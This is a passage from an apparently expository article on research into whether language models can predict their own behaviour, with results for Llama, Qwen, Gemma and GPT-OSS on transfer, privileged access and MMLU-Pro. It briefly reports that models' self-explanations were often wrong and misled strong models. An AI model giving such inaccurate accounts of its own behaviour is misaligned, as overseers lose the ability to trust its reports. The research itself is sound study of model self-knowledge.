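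Training on one kind of self-prediction sometimes helped with another. Llama was better at choosing the most disruptive of three edits after training on parts of prompts (a skill of 0.15) than after training on that task itself (0.07). But results were uneven, and Qwen got worse at predicting its full output after training only on that task. Fine-tuning on example answers worked less well than reinforcement learning. After Llama trained this way on one task, its average across the benchmark fell below its starting level, partly because it answered other types of question with gibberish.

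*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports wider transfer from more natural data. Its system looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The model had apparently based its answer on the input names instead of the function's arithmetic.

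They trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new cases, on conversations from a different source, and on prompts containing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

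Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of one model's behaviour, then on records of the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues had less uniform results: Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS, each model was better at predicting itself.

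*Me, Myself, and π* reports that, without special training, leading models each tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models did, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Song and colleagues' objection about similarity applies here too, so the advantage may not come from inner access.

The same paper shows how ordinary fine-tuning can produce self-prediction as a by-product. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with particular, randomly chosen words. Afterwards the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although it had not been trained on such questions. It may have needed only a simple association between prompt and word, because the question about the first word included the original prompt, which already triggered the right word. The researchers also restricted the possible answers to the 50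 words used in training.

None of this makes a model better at the behaviour it predicts. Gemma could learn that the names max and min would mislead it and still misread the function. The training methods depend to some extent on the behaviour staying much the same. Zeng and colleagues recorded each model's behaviour before training and kept using those records as the correct answers, so a large change in behaviour would have made the answers outdated.

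### When self-prediction helps the main task

Zeng and colleagues did check one broader effect of self-prediction training, the change in scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. Llama rose from 44.3% to 46.9%, while Qwen fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS from 73.6% to 68.5%. The losses count against the idea that learning to predict oneself brings a general improvement, but they don't show that self-prediction is harmful, because fine-tuning on any narrow task might have had similar effects.

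Work on predicting internal states goes back further. In 2024 Premakumar and colleagues trained image and text classifiers to predict their own activations as well as the correct labels, and found that the networks became simpler, apparently because a simpler network is easier to predict. Simplicity can help a network generalise, but it doesn't necessarily make the network more accurate.

A common extra loss in reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict how its representation of the situation will change after an action. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found this loss crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that it helps when rewards carry little information, because it also trains the network to retain details of the situation.

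*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It derives, for simple linear networks, that the benefit of an extra training task depends on how closely the task relates to the main one and how noisy its answers are. The key's current location is closely related to its location after the next sentence, so predicting the next internal state should help with tracking. Predicting whether a misleading hint would change an answer should help less, because that has much less to do with where the key is.

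NextLat also counts as self-prediction in a sense, since the small network predicts the transformer's own activations. But those activations summarise the text, so predicting how they will change means predicting how the story's state will change. The finished model doesn't keep the part that made the predictions. Teoh and colleagues compare one term of their loss to *distillation*, in which one network learns from another's outputs, which suggests a way to test whether the "self" matters. Researchers could train one transformer using its own next vectors as the target, and another using vectors from a separate network that reads the same text. If both improved equally at tracking, the benefit would come from having a detailed target about the story, whichever network supplied it.
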